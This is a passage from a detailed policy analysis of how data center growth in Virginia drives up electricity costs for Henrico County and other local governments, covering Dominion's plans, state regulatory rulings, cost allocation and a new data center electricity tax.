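| 25% | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | almost none |
| 50% | $2.1 billion | $4.3 billion | loss of $2.2 billion |

The exemption therefore pays for itself only if it attracted at least three-quarters of the investment. JLARC has since estimated that share to be as high as 100%, but it is difficult to know what a company would have done under a different law. Localities receive $3.6 billion of the $5.3 billion, while the state gives up most of the sales tax. The calculation counts only taxes, so it leaves out any increase in what schools and households pay for electricity because of data centers.

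### How Henrico became a second hub

Henrico offered new internet connections. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 exposed the risk of depending on too few routes for internet traffic to Europe, so companies wanted cables that landed farther south. Three subsea cables reach land at Virginia Beach: one from Spain, one from France, and one from Brazil and Puerto Rico. The lines follow Interstate 64 to White Oak Technology Park in eastern Henrico. QTS opened a network exchange there in 2017, the year the county cut its equipment tax to 40 cents.

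Meta built a data center on 130 acres in the same park. A Meta spokesperson told The Richmonder that the company chose Henrico for its fiber, workers and community partners. In May 2024 the county approved a request by the developer Hourigan to rezone 622 acres, including parts of two Civil War battlefields, for data centers. A company affiliated with QTS bought about 98 acres from the retailer LL Flooring, and DC Blox bought a former flea market and planned to build on about five of its 30 acres.

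Axios reported in 2025 that Northern Virginia was close to its power capacity, which sent developers south and added to the demand there. New data centers in the Richmond market, which here included Fredericksburg, could draw 720 MW, and companies leased about 90% of that within six months. Another 9,000 MW of projects were waiting, though many of them may never open. Axios got its figures from Avison Young, a real estate firm.

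Residents had other concerns. Aileen Rivera, who has lived in Henrico since 1993 and is active in environmental groups, called the data centers a liability and wanted the county's development authority to consult residents more. She lives in Varina, in the county's East End, which had seen little large development. JLARC found that 38% of Henrico's data center sites were within 200 feet of land zoned for housing. Some people who live near data centers in Virginia complain of constant low-frequency noise.

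In June 2025 Henrico began requiring special permits for new data centers, which give the county and residents more opportunity to examine each project. Elsewhere in the region, the developer Tract withdrew a proposal in Chesterfield after the planning commission voted against it, and Amazon dropped a large project in Louisa County after residents objected.

Henrico's permits can keep a data center away from a neighborhood, but they do little to protect the county from higher electricity prices. Dominion buys fuel and capacity for its whole system, so a data center that moves from Henrico to Louisa still adds to the same demand. The schools' fuel charge does not depend on the data center's location.

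### Dominion's plan for the next two decades

Forecasters agree that Virginia will need much more electricity, but their estimates cover different areas and periods.

| Forecast | Area | Increase in demand |
|---|---|---|
| JLARC, reported by The Richmonder | Virginia, if nothing limits growth | about 100% in 10 years |
| Utility Dive, February 2026 | Dominion's territory | about 105% in 15 years |
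| Dominion, in a 2025 case before the SCC | customers that Dominion itself supplies | about 54% in 15 years |
| State energy plan, October 2026 | Virginia | 98% by 2050 |

The figures in the Utility Dive and Dominion rows are calculated from annual growth rates of 4.9% and 2.9%. The rates differ partly because some customers in the area use Dominion's transmission lines but get their power from electric cooperatives or other suppliers. The last row comes from *Gov. Spanberger unveils Virginia Energy Plan as power demand set to spike* (Thompson, 2026). Doubling by 2050 would mean growth of about 2.9% a year, while JLARC's forecast implies about 7%. A utility that builds for the faster rate will need far more plants in the next ten years.

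Dominion files a long-term plan for what it expects to build, called an integrated resource plan, with the SCC. The latest, filed on October 15, 2026, includes nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). That is more than Dominion's entire current gas fleet in Virginia. Dominion was already planning new gas plants in its 2025 update, when it expected to add 33 GW of power over 20 years, a quarter of it from gas, WHRO (2025) reported. Solar was to supply 53%, wind 10%, and batteries and small nuclear reactors 6% each.

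Even with solar's large share, Dominion still needs other plants at peak times. Its record load came during a cold spell in January, when demand can be high before sunrise and after sunset. Batteries can move some solar power to those hours, but Dominion had only 36 MW of storage in operation in 2025, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Combined Reports* (2025). Heckt (2026), in *Dominion proposes largest-ever increase of solar and storage projects*, reported on December 3 that Dominion had proposed 2,800 MW of solar and storage in eight Virginia localities.

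Dominion's long-term plan is nonbinding, as Andrews (2025) noted of the 2025 version in *Dominion plans more natural gas, solar in 20-year forecast*. The State Corporation Commission can still reject any plant in it. To learn how much of the construction in the 2024 plan depended on data centers, the commission had Dominion do additional modeling that removed the projected growth in data center load from both its cheapest plan and one that complied with Virginia's clean energy law (Virginia State Corporation Commission, 2025).

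The spending has already begun to rise. Dominion invested about $4.2 billion in Virginia in 2024, including $1.6 billion in power plants, $1.2 billion in high-voltage transmission lines and $1.3 billion in the local distribution network. In February 2026 Utility Dive reported that Dominion's parent company planned to spend $65 billion by 2030. That averages about $13 billion a year over five years, but it includes spending on the company's other businesses.

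*Data center demand surges* (Locke, 2026) reports that Dominion's 2026 plan suggests electric bills could rise by more than $100 over 20 years. If that means $100 a month on top of the $171.51 that a Henrico household paid at the start of 2026, the bill would rise by 58%, or about 2.3% a year. That average is not much faster than inflation in recent decades, but bills can rise much more in a single year, as Henrico's 25% increase shows.

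### From a forecast to a charge on the bill

A gas plant in Chesterfield County shows how growing demand turns into a cost for customers. On March 3, 2025, Dominion asked the SCC for permission to build the Chesterfield Energy Reliability Center, a 944 MW plant with four gas turbines, on the site of a retired coal unit. It is a peaking plant, meant for the days when demand is highest. Dominion expected it to cost $1.47 billion, not counting financing, and to be running by June 2029.

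The Virginia Clean Economy Act of 2020 bars the SCC from approving a utility's new fossil-fuel plant unless the utility has met its energy-saving targets and shown that the plant is cheaper than alternatives such as storage. The only exception is for a threat to reliability. Nobody in the case disputed that Dominion had missed its targets, so the company had to show that reliability would be threatened without the plant.

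Dominion pointed to the record capacity prices and noted that its zone had not secured enough capacity for 2025/26. The company had also retired more than 2,500 MW of older plants since 2020. Its forecast, which the attorney general's office cited on behalf of consumers, showed a shortfall of about 2,000 MW from 2029 to 2031 even with the new plant.

Environmental groups and a clean energy association accepted that Dominion needed more power but argued that it had not shown that this plant was the best way to get it. A Sierra Club witness believed that a different mix of resources could meet the same needs. The public sent nearly 2,000 written comments, and 83 people testified.

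On November 25, 2025, the Virginia State Corporation Commission sided with Dominion and found an "imminent reliability threat". It called data centers a significant factor but also cited the growing share of solar and wind power, whose output varies with the weather, and the supply shortage across PJM. The regulators acknowledged that demand forecasts might be somewhat too high, especially for later years, but considered the near-term pressure real. They also warned Dominion that its next gas plant would require an open bidding process and stronger analysis than the company's own long-term plan.

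To charge customers for the plant, Dominion then asked for a rider that would collect $35.7 million in 2026 and add $0.60 a month to a typical household's bill. The charge will rise once the plant opens, because until then the law lets the utility collect only financing costs, not the cost of the plant itself.

The charge will rise once the plant is running. If Dominion recovered the $1.47 billion evenly over 30 years and earned 7% on the unrecovered balance, the first full year would cost about $150 million, not counting fuel and operating costs. That is about four times the initial rider, so a household might pay $2 or more a month. The plant's earnings in PJM's capacity market would offset part of the cost.

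Henrico's government does not pay the household rider. VEPGA's contract fixes its base rate until June 2028, a year before the plant is due to open, so the county would probably start paying most of its share of the plant's cost under the next contract.

The next gas plants will show whether the SCC's warning was right. In September 2026, Canary Media's *Virginia kept its climate law. Dominion sees a loophole* described a 3 GW plant that Dominion has proposed to power data centers. It would be about three times the size of the Chesterfield plant. If Dominion built all 9 GW at Chesterfield's cost per megawatt, it would spend about $14 billion, though plants designed to run more of the year usually cost more.

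### New lines for new customers

A data center also needs a connection to the grid, which can take longer than the building. For example, Dominion Energy's *Dominion 2026 Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (2026) lists a new 230-kilovolt connection for a data center customer in Stafford County. Dominion presented the need in December 2023 and a solution in October 2025. It is now adding the project to its 2026 local plan, and construction will follow.

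PJM separately checks the whole region for places where growing demand or a retired plant could overload existing lines. To build a large new line, Dominion must also get a certificate from the SCC, which considers the need for the line, its route, its effects on the environment and nearby communities, and its contribution to reliability.

When regulators decide who should pay for equipment, it matters whether the equipment serves a single data center or helps everyone connected to the grid. In August 2026 the SCC ordered Dominion to assign some transmission costs directly to data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*).

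### Gas turbines and diesel generators on site

By July 2026 some data center developers were proposing to generate their own power rather than wait for a grid connection, many of them with gas turbines, according to Henrico Citizen's *Data centers want to build their own gas turbines*. The article raises the question of whether this would let them get around the state's renewable energy laws, which focus on utilities.

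A data center that gets all its power from on-site turbines doesn't add to the demand in PJM's auction or require Dominion to buy more electricity, but it burns the same natural gas that Dominion buys. If enough data centers did this, they could push up the price of gas, and with it the fuel charge that accounts for most of Henrico's increase. Any data center that later connected to the grid would add to electricity demand unless it kept its turbines running.

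Data centers also keep rows of diesel generators to stay online during a power cut, and the sales tax exemption covers them too. Cardinal News cites estimates that electrical equipment makes up 40% to 45% of the cost of a data center, much of it for backup. Operators could help the grid by switching to this backup equipment for a few hours during a shortage, which is one way to meet PJM's proposed requirement for flexible operation. But running diesel engines more often would expose people living nearby to more noise and exhaust.

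### If the data centers never arrive

Dominion's contracts protect other customers best when equipment serves only one data center. A company that cancels after signing a construction letter must repay what Dominion invested on its behalf. Companies must also put down deposits for equipment with long delivery times. A company that cancels before that stage loses little, since $250,000 is trivial for a 300 MW campus. Power plants to supply that campus would cost about $470 million at Chesterfield's price per megawatt.

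Power plants are the greater risk because Dominion builds them for its whole system. Blackwell's letter mentions no requirement that data centers pay for a plant Dominion no longer needs. If demand falls short, the remaining customers must cover the plant's cost unless the SCC refuses to let Dominion recover it.

An unneeded plant would still earn money from PJM, but probably much less than Dominion had expected. If PJM credited the Chesterfield plant with 79% of its output, as it does for its reference plant, the plant would earn about $88 million a year at the capped price of $325 per megawatt per day. That is more than half of its estimated $150 million annual cost. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, it would earn only $8 million. If the data centers expected across the region were not built, the capacity price would fall, and the plant would lose most of its income from PJM when Dominion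 had fewer customers to pay for the plant. Customers would save money, though, on any capacity that Dominion still had to buy.

The risk of this one plant becoming surplus is modest. Dominion expected to be 2,000 MW short even with Chesterfield running, so demand would have to fall about that far below the forecast before the plant became surplus. The risk grows with each additional plant, and the 9 GW in the new plan leaves less room for error.

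Dominion also has a financial reason to build. It makes no profit on fuel, but its application for the Chesterfield plant assumed a 9.7% return on the shareholders' part of the investment. This doesn't mean its forecast is wrong, and building too little can also be expensive for customers, who are already paying for electricity bought at high prices because demand grew faster than Dominion's supply. But because Dominion profits from new plants while its customers bear much of the risk, the SCC's insistence on better evidence for the next plant matters to Henrico too.

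## Who pays for the new load, and whether the rules protect counties

The gas plant planned for Chesterfield will serve all of Dominion's customers, so its cost has to be divided among customer groups, under rules that regulators call cost allocation. Since November 2025 Virginia has adopted several measures to make data centers pay more. Most of them apply to customers whose rates the State Corporation Commission (SCC) sets, but Henrico's schools and offices buy their power under a contract instead.

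### How the method of division moves money

Suppose a utility has two classes of customers, schools and data centers, and spends $10 million a year on plants and wires that serve both. Each class's load peaks at 100 MW. The data centers run day and night and average 90 MW, while the schools average 40 MW. Total demand peaks late on a hot afternoon, when the data centers draw 100 MW and the schools, some of which have closed for the day, draw 80 MW.

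| How the utility divides the $10 million | Schools pay | Data centers pay |
|---|---|---|
| By each class's own highest load | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| By "average and excess" | $4.6 million | $5.4 million |
| By load at the hour of highest total demand | $4.4 million | $5.6 million |
| By energy used over the year | $3.1 million | $6.9 million |

The schools would save $1.9 million a year if the utility allocated the cost by energy use instead of by each customer class's own peak demand, even if nobody's electricity use changed. Both methods are defensible. A utility needs enough plants to meet demand in the busiest hour, which is a reason to charge by peak demand. But it also spends more on some plants because they produce cheap electricity all year, and customers who use electricity around the clock benefit most from those plants.

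Dominion divides the cost of its power plants among customer classes using the "average and excess" method. It allocates part of the cost by each class's average load, and the rest by how far each class's own peak rises above its average. In the example, the schools' peak is 60 MW above their average and the data centers' peak is only 10 MW above theirs, so the schools pay most of the second part.

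If more data centers add 100 MW at the busiest hour, the schools' share under the third method in the table falls from 44% to 29%. The schools pay less than before if the new data centers add less than about $5.6 million a year to the shared cost. If they add $10 million, the schools pay $5.7 million, which is $1.3 million more than before. New data centers can therefore lower other customers' bills when they are cheap to serve, but they raise those bills when each new megawatt costs more than the earlier ones did.

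A different percentage may not solve that problem. Andrew Major, an attorney for the SCC, argued in July 2026 that new large customers benefited from "a glaring cross-class subsidization" whatever the allocation method (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*). The alternative is direct assignment, in which the customer who makes a piece of equipment necessary pays for it.

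Before a utility divides costs among homes, businesses and data centers, it normally separates out the cost of serving customers its regulator does not cover, which here include the local governments in VEPGA. Those governments gain nothing if the SCC only changes how the remaining customers split their share. They can gain if a rule removes a cost from Dominion's total, or if Dominion changes how it separates their costs from everyone else's.

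### The SCC's order of November 2025

The Virginia State Corporation Commission raised Dominion's base rates by $565.7 million for 2026 and by another $209.9 million for 2027, about two-thirds of what the company had requested. The second increase adds $2.36 a month to a typical household's bill from January 2027. The SCC also set Dominion's allowed profit at 9.8% of shareholders' investment. Dominion had asked for 10.4%, while a witness for Clean Virginia recommended 6.01% and one for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, recommended 8.9%. (Data center companies and households both save money when Dominion earns less.)

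Many people told the SCC that Dominion wanted the increase mainly to subsidize data centers. Dominion's cost study gives this claim some support. It compares what each class pays, after costs, with the value of the equipment that serves it. In 2024, Dominion earned a 6.28% return from the customers who will make up the new data center class, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting, and 20.75% from the remaining large business customers. The data centers still covered their costs and provided some profit. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01% and 22.41%, but these figures are weaker evidence of who is subsidizing whom because the study divided transmission costs using the average and excess method, while actual transmission rates use a different one.

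Dominion had also planned to spend up to $1.5 billion on substations and other local equipment for data centers, but the SCC removed $853 million because some of the growth might not happen, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Legislature Bucks Governor’s Amendments to Dominion-Backed Bill*. Dominion can recover the money later if it has to build the equipment and spends prudently.

The new class, GS-5, starts on January 1, 2027. It covers customers with a demand of at least 25 MW at one site and an average load of at least 75% of their peak, a definition that fits large data centers but not schools. These customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted demand for transmission and local distribution, and at least 60% for generation, even if they use less. A data center that contracts for 300 MW but uses 123 MW, or 41%, the industry's average in 2025, would pay for 255 MW of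 transmission and distribution and 180 MW of generation.

A company that signs up after the start date must also commit to 14 years, including up to four years to build up its load. It must post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $450 million for this data center, though a strong credit rating can reduce that to $135 million. If the company leaves early, it owes the remaining minimum charges as an exit fee. With three years' notice, it can give up 20% of its capacity for free, and another 30% if a different customer takes it over.

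These terms cover much of the risk that Dominion builds for data centers that never arrive, but they have gaps. Companies that sign service agreements before 2027 avoid the 14-year term and the collateral, and Dominion already had more than 12 GW under such agreements in October 2026. Data centers that have been customers since before 2016 are exempt from the minimum charges. The minimum generation charge excludes PJM capacity, the cost that data centers raise most directly.

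The equipment can also outlast the contract. An expert witness for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group in northern Virginia, calculated that 61% of the capital costs of serving data centers would still be unrecovered after 14 years. That figure would be correct for equipment that Dominion pays off evenly over about 36 years. A data center that stays after year 14 must keep paying the minimum charges, so other customers bear the remaining cost only if it leaves and nobody replaces it.

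Some large customers pay PJM's wholesale price for generation instead of Dominion's average cost. Dominion regards this as protection for other customers, because the large customers pay more when Dominion's own market purchases become more expensive. But Dominion and the SCC's staff agreed that costs can shift to other customers if the market price is below the standard rate and these large customers use more electricity than Dominion has to buy from the market anyway. The SCC set no explicit cap but told Dominion to keep participation within its shortfall of energy and capacity.

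The SCC's order left the allocation of generation costs unchanged but told Dominion to develop three alternatives to the pure average and excess method for its next rate review, in 2027, so new rates could follow in January 2028. One alternative must give more weight to customers' load at the system's peaks in at least six months of the year. In the example above, switching entirely from average and excess to allocating costs by load in the busiest hour would save the schools only about 3%.

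Consumer groups expect households to benefit. Clean Virginia's *The Path to Affordable Power* (2026) argues that the current method charges homes too much compared with data centers, and the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) thought other methods would probably correct that. The Thomas Jefferson Institute, a conservative think tank, is more skeptical, warning in *The SCC Decides Dominion’s Rates and Profits Go Up* that political pressure in these reviews always favors cutting homeowners' costs by raising those of businesses. VEPGA's members would lack the political weight of either homeowners or businesses, since voters pay a school's electricity bill only through their taxes.

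None of these rates apply directly to VEPGA's members, but Burr and Lord attribute the members' higher contract price to Dominion's increased cost of providing service. GS-5 can help members indirectly if its charges and collateral keep other customers from paying for unused equipment. The SCC left open how Dominion should credit exit fees to customers, so a data center's exit fee might not lower a county's bill.

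### The law that would have moved capacity costs

Early in 2026, Senator Louise Lucas and Delegate Destiny LeVere Bolling proposed a larger change. Their bill would have made Dominion ask the SCC to charge GS-5 customers the full net cost of the capacity Dominion buys in PJM's auctions. GS-5 customers would also have paid the financing costs of new local equipment for data centers until it was in use.

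Lucas asked the staff of the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) what this would do to bills. Kimberly Pate of the SCC (2026) replied on February 5 with estimates for 2027, which assumed that the SCC would approve the whole plan.

| Customers | Estimated change in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Typical household | $5.52 less a month |
| Small to large businesses outside GS-5 | 2.9% to 3.7% less |
| GS-5 customers | 15.8% more |
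| State government accounts | $8.3 million less a year |
| Local government accounts | $19.1 million less a year |

The savings for local governments would have been about 2.8% of what VEPGA's members now pay. Henrico's proportional share would have been roughly $700,000 a year, or 14% of its $5 million increase. The estimated savings are larger than the $12 million that the VEPGA contract adds for capacity in July 2027, which suggests that members' rates already included some of these costs. VEPGA would probably have had to secure the savings in its contract.

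Dominion supported the transfer. Joe Reid, its lawyer, told legislators data centers accounted for all the growth in load, while demand from other customer classes was flat. He also said all customers were paying to finance substations that take several years to build. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition objected that the bill bypassed the normal process for setting rates. She suggested companies build and pay for their own substations, which would spare other customers the full cost instead of only the financing.

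The bill did not become law in the form Pate had modeled. In April, Governor Abigail Spanberger proposed what WHRO called "sweeping alterations", and legislators accepted her amendment removing the instructions to Dominion. Even the original bill had required the SCC only to consider moving an estimated $1.3 billion of costs to data centers, and the SCC might not have approved the move. The SCC had rejected similar requests before, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Governor Signs Dominion-Backed Bills. All Eyes on Regulators Now*.

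The Virginia General Assembly instead told the SCC to "take all measures to reasonably ensure" that other customers do not subsidize GS-5 customers or pay higher approved rates because of them. The SCC must do this when it sets generation and distribution rates in Dominion's regular reviews. The next review is in 2027, so the law provides no fixed discount in January 2027 and could first affect base rates a year later. The 15.8% increase and the savings of about 3% are therefore estimates for a bill that Virginia did not adopt.

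The new wording is stronger in one way, because it requires the SCC to prevent a subsidy rather than merely consider a proposal. But the law does not define a subsidy, and the companies, consumer groups and Dominion can each present a cost study that supports its own position. GS-5 customers with at least 200 workers in manufacturing, other industry or warehousing could also opt out by July 1, 2026. Data storage does not count, so the exception mostly protects factories and shipyards from rules designed for data centers.

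It is also unclear how much the law protects local governments. VEPGA's members are plainly "other customers of the utility", a phrase the law uses, but the SCC's duty arises when it approves rates, and it does not approve the rates these members pay. VEPGA could argue in its next negotiation that Dominion should not charge schools for costs the SCC has assigned to data centers. That would be a good argument under the law, but VEPGA would have no regulator to enforce it.

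Consumer groups disliked other parts of the law. Dominion can spend an average of up to $900,000 a mile to bury local power lines, and legislators refused to give the SCC more freedom to reject the work. Inside Climate News put the cost of the existing line-burial program at $4.88 a month for a typical household, nearly as much as the $5.52 that Pate had estimated households would save. Brennan Gilmore of Clean Virginia wanted Spanberger to veto the bill, which also allowed Dominion to finance its fuel shortfall, but she signed it.

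### Lines and substations for a single customer

The 2026 law covers generation and distribution but not the high-voltage transmission grid. The SCC considered transmission charges separately in July 2026, in a yearly case that is usually routine. Dominion wanted to recover about $1.5 billion through Rider T-1, the charge households and businesses pay for transmission.

Dominion's customers had already paid heavily to connect data centers. SCC staff testified that 25 of the 59 transmission lines Dominion had built since 2021 were directly related to particular data centers and had cost about $2.8 billion (Aton, 2026, *Virginia mulls shifting major grid costs to data centers*). Including indirectly related projects brings the total to $6.2 billion, about three-quarters of Dominion's spending on transmission lines. The larger total is a less certain measure of the costs data centers caused,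 because a line built for growth can also make the grid more reliable for others.

Future costs could be higher. If every data center in Dominion's 70,000 MW of requests came online, the company might have to build about 230 substations at $26 million to $52 million each, or $6 billion to $12 billion in total. Under the existing rules, everyone in Dominion's zone would share the cost of any substations it built.

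Spanberger's officials, consumer advocates and environmental groups asked the SCC to apply a "but-for" test. Under this test, if Dominion would not have built a line or substation without one large customer, that customer pays for it. Senator Russet Perry, whose bill on the subject had failed, also testified in favor of the test, according to States Newsroom's *SCC considers making data centers shoulder more of the cost of transmission* (2026).

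The companies wanted a slower or voluntary approach. Microsoft's lawyers argued that a three-month case was too short for such a change, and one noted that Pennsylvania had spent more than a year on its rules for large customers. Amazon proposed letting developers pay for their own equipment in return for a faster connection, and its witness warned of "an overcorrection" now that several protections overlap. Dominion also thought it might be too early for more changes, but it suggested either charging specific facilities or spreading the costs over the whole GS-5 class.

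On July 31 the SCC decided to make the payments mandatory and ordered Dominion to write a policy requiring large customers to contribute to the cost of their substations and the lines that connect them to the main grid. The payment covers what the customer's own transmission charges would not recover (Aton, 2026, *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*). For example, if a $40 million substation would bring in $25 million through those charges, the customer would pay the other $15 million up front.

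Households benefit from a separate change in the same case. Dominion first proposed adding $2.90 a month to a typical bill for transmission, then lowered this to $0.94 in June. States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026) attributes the reduction partly to GS-5's 85% minimum charge for transmission, and the SCC approved the revised calculation. Utility Dive reported that the adjustment for minimum demand lowers the residential class's allocation factor by up to 2.84% and raises the factor for GS-4, the existing class for large businesses, by up to 4.33%. Neither change to the division among classes automatically lowers a VEPGA member's contract price.

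The policy on dedicated equipment affects counties more directly. When a data center company pays for a substation itself, Dominion needs to collect less from its other customers, including local governments. Suppose VEPGA's members pay 3% of Dominion's transmission costs, and Dominion recovers a tenth of the cost of its equipment each year. If large customers paid for $6 billion of substations, the members would avoid $18 million a year, more than the $12 million for capacity in their contract. The actual savings would be smaller if the payments covered only part of the cost or if companies built fewer data centers. They would also take years to appear, because Dominion has not yet built most of this equipment.

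According to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*, the new policy will apply to new or expanding customers, so it does not refund the $2.8 billion already spent. It also leaves out bigger lines that serve several data centers or a whole region, such as Valley Link, a 115-mile line from Lynchburg to Culpeper that would bring more power to northern Virginia. The SCC may later charge the GS-5 class for such projects, but wants "a more deliberate approach" first.

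In the Piedmont Environmental Council's *The Virginia State Corporation Commission takes important first step* (2026), Chris Miller, the conservation group's president, called the decision an important first step but noted that it does not settle who pays for billions of dollars of regional lines or for Dominion's proposed gas plants. The plants may matter more for Henrico, because a school's share of the cost of a 3 GW gas plant depends on generation rules that the SCC has not yet changed.

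Riley expected the decision to continue a trend of data centers paying a growing share of transmission costs while households pay less. In comments to PJM a month earlier, the Virginia State Corporation Commission and Data Center Coalition (2026) had written that the coalition's members were "fully committed to bearing the costs" of serving their load. The companies and their critics agree that data centers should pay these costs but disagree about which costs to include. Dominion claimed that Virginia's protections for households were already among the strongest in the country.

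The SCC gave Dominion until late October to file the policy, and Microsoft had until November to appeal the order (DiGangi, 2026, *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*). Spanberger predicted that Virginians would save hundreds of millions of dollars, but the amount depends on the final policy and on how many data centers companies build.

### Where the electricity tax goes

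Virginia's new tax on data centers started on July 1, 2026. Until June 30, 2028, operators pay 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use, including electricity from their own generators. A data center that averages 90 MW over a year would owe about $8.7 million.

The Virginia General Assembly's budget item *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) puts up to $600 million a year into the state's general fund. Any revenue above that, after administrative costs, goes back to data center operators in proportion to what they paid. Operators would reach the cap at about 54.5 billion kWh a year ($600 million divided by $0.011 per kWh), an average load of about 6,200 MW. If they used 60 billion kWh, they would pay $660 million and get about $60 million back, lowering the effective tax to about 1 cent per kWh.

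The often-quoted $600 million a year is a cap, and data centers may owe less than that in the first year. If the 3,583 MW that SWVA Today reported for Virginia's data centers is their average load, they use about 31 billion kWh a year and would owe $345 million. They would have to use 74% more electricity to reach the cap. The $345 million estimate could be too low because their load is growing quickly.

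None of the revenue lowers electricity bills under this item. The general fund pays for state services, and the only refunds go to data centers. The budget text contains no mechanism to shield households from the cost of infrastructure for data centers, although The Connection wrote that the tax does this. Mark Christie, a former federal and state energy regulator, told the newspaper that the measure "will do nothing to protect residential consumers from cost-shifting". His criticism applies equally to schools and county offices.

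Henrico could also benefit through state school funding. The Governor of Virginia announced that the same budget includes a record $2 billion in new money for public education, and the tax helps fill the general fund that pays for schools. But the state distributes school aid by a formula that does not account for a district's electricity bill. If a county's aid falls short and its electricity price rises, it gets no extra money for having data centers nearby.

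The tax could also slow demand by making Virginia more expensive for data centers, but the effect is probably small because the state kept their sales tax exemption. In fiscal year 2025, that exemption saved the industry more than three times the new tax's $600 million maximum. In *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), Kyle Wingfield, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, advised companies to include the tax in their plans and expect further changes.

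A legislative committee is studying other ways for the state to collect revenue from data centers and must make recommendations by December 15, 2026. If the tax brought in the full $600 million, less than a quarter of it would cover the extra $134 million that VEPGA's members are paying this year. Legislators would have to change the budget to spend the money that way.

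## How much of the increase data centers explain

Neither Dominion nor VEPGA has published an estimate of how much of the 25% increase comes from data centers. A rough estimate is possible from the figures that Burr and Lord gave VEPGA's members. Data centers could account for between almost none and about 45% of the increase, and about 20% is a reasonable guess. Even if they account for 45%, Henrico's rates would have risen by more than 10% without them.

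### The competing explanations

The headlines that blamed data centers for the whole increase came with no breakdown of it. Clean Virginia makes a more careful argument, but about household bills. The group blames dependence on fossil fuels, data center growth, regulation that rewards utilities for spending, and national cost pressures that poor oversight made worse. It attributes July's household fuel increase only "in part" to data centers. The group describes the 65% rise in the average household bill between July 2007 and July 2025 as "far outpacing inflation", but consumer prices rose about 55% over the same period. Bills rose much faster in the past year, by roughly 20%, to more than $180 a month.

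Burr and Lord rank fuel first and capacity second among the causes of the increase. They say the demand growth behind the capacity shortage comes "primarily but not exclusively" from data centers, but they do not say how much of the increase data centers explain. Henrico officials have not tied the increase to data centers, Henrico Citizen reported.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the fuel charge also covers the power Dominion has to buy when data centers raise demand above what its own plants can supply.

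The industry's main answer is that large customers help pay for a grid that everyone uses. The data center company CloudHQ hired Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), a consultancy, to test this on Dominion's system. E3's *The Load Factor Effect* (2026) models the system with and without its past data center growth and compares household rates in 2023. The design is sensible, but 2023 came before the jump in capacity prices and the fuel shortfall that Henrico is now repaying.

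The industry also points to the taxes data centers pay. *The Impact of Data Centers on Virginia's State and Local Economies*, a 2026 Northern Virginia Technology Council report that Dominion and CloudHQ helped sponsor, credits data centers with $1.3 billion a year in property taxes in Northern Virginia and more than $1.5 billion in state taxes. This revenue matters to county budgets but doesn't affect the price of electricity.

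### An estimate from the contract

VEPGA's members pay $134 million more in the contract's first year, $42 million of it for base rates and $92 million for fuel.

The low case counts only the $12 million for purchased capacity, the one cost that Burr and Lord expressly tie to capacity. Members start paying it in July 2027, so the low case is zero in the first year and about 6% of the total increase in the second.

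For the high case, data centers get the blame for the entire base rate increase, which is 31% of the total. They also get part of the fuel increase, under two assumptions:

- Purchased power makes up 40% of the fuel increase, the same as the share of its electricity that Dominion imported in 2024, according to Saller.
- Data centers caused half of those purchases, because Dominion's imports doubled from 20% in 2020 while data center demand was growing.

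Together these assumptions attribute a fifth of the fuel increase, or $18.4 million, to data centers.

The middle case counts half as much purchased power as the high case. For base rates, it uses $19.1 million. Kimberly Pate of the SCC estimated that local governments would save that amount in 2027 if data centers paid for Dominion's purchased capacity and for financing their own local equipment.

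| First contract year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate increase due to data centers | none | $19.1 million | $42 million |
| Fuel increase due to data centers | none | $9.2 million | $18.4 million |
| Total, out of $134 million | none | $28.3 million | $60.4 million |
| Share of the increase | 0% | 21% | 45% |
| Part of Henrico's extra $5 million | none | $1.1 million | $2.3 million |

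Without data centers, members' bills would still have risen by about 20% in the middle case and 14% in the high case.

Both ends of the range are unlikely. Zero is inconsistent with testimony from the SCC's staff that Dominion had failed to keep up with growing purchases of power. The high case assumes that Dominion would not have raised base rates without data centers, but the company also has to replace old equipment and pay more for materials and labor. The middle case could be too high or too low. Pate's figure probably includes some capacity costs that members were already paying before July 2026, but it leaves out the cost of power plants and regional lines that Dominion built for growing demand.

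Data centers' share of the increase could exceed the high case. Attributing all of the purchased power to them, instead of half, would raise it to 59%. The estimate also leaves out any effect data centers have on the price of gas. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, calculate that generating power for data centers took about 2% of the gas used in the United States in 2024. They expect the effect on gas prices to have been small, partly because exports tie the American price to a much larger world market. But they add that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz weakened that link by filling the country's export terminals to capacity, so domestic demand may now affect prices more.

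The low case could also be too high. If data centers pay more toward Dominion's existing plants and wires than they add in new costs, they lower everyone else's base rate, and their contribution to the base-rate part of the increase is negative.

Dominion's workpapers, the calculations behind its proposal, would narrow the range considerably. VEPGA's consultants have seen them, but the contract materials that Burr and Lord list for members do not include them. Three would help most:

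- **The cost study behind the base rate request** should show how much of the $42 million pays for purchased capacity, new plants, transmission and ordinary running costs.
- **The fuel calculation** should separate the fuel Dominion burned from the power it bought, with the amounts and prices of each. Dominion also sends VEPGA monthly fuel reports, which may contain some of this.
- **The load forecast** would make it possible to repeat both calculations without data center growth.

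The first two would probably rule out one end of the range, but without the third, analysts would still have to guess how much Dominion would have bought or built anyway.

### Why new demand can lower prices or raise them

Much of a utility's spending is on plants and wires that cost the same no matter how much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kWh a year. It spends $60 million on plants and wires and $30 million on fuel and purchased power, so its average price is 9 cents per kWh. Then a data center adds 100 million kWh to its annual sales.

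| Invented utility | Total cost | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $90 million | 9.0 cents |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $94 million | 8.5 cents |
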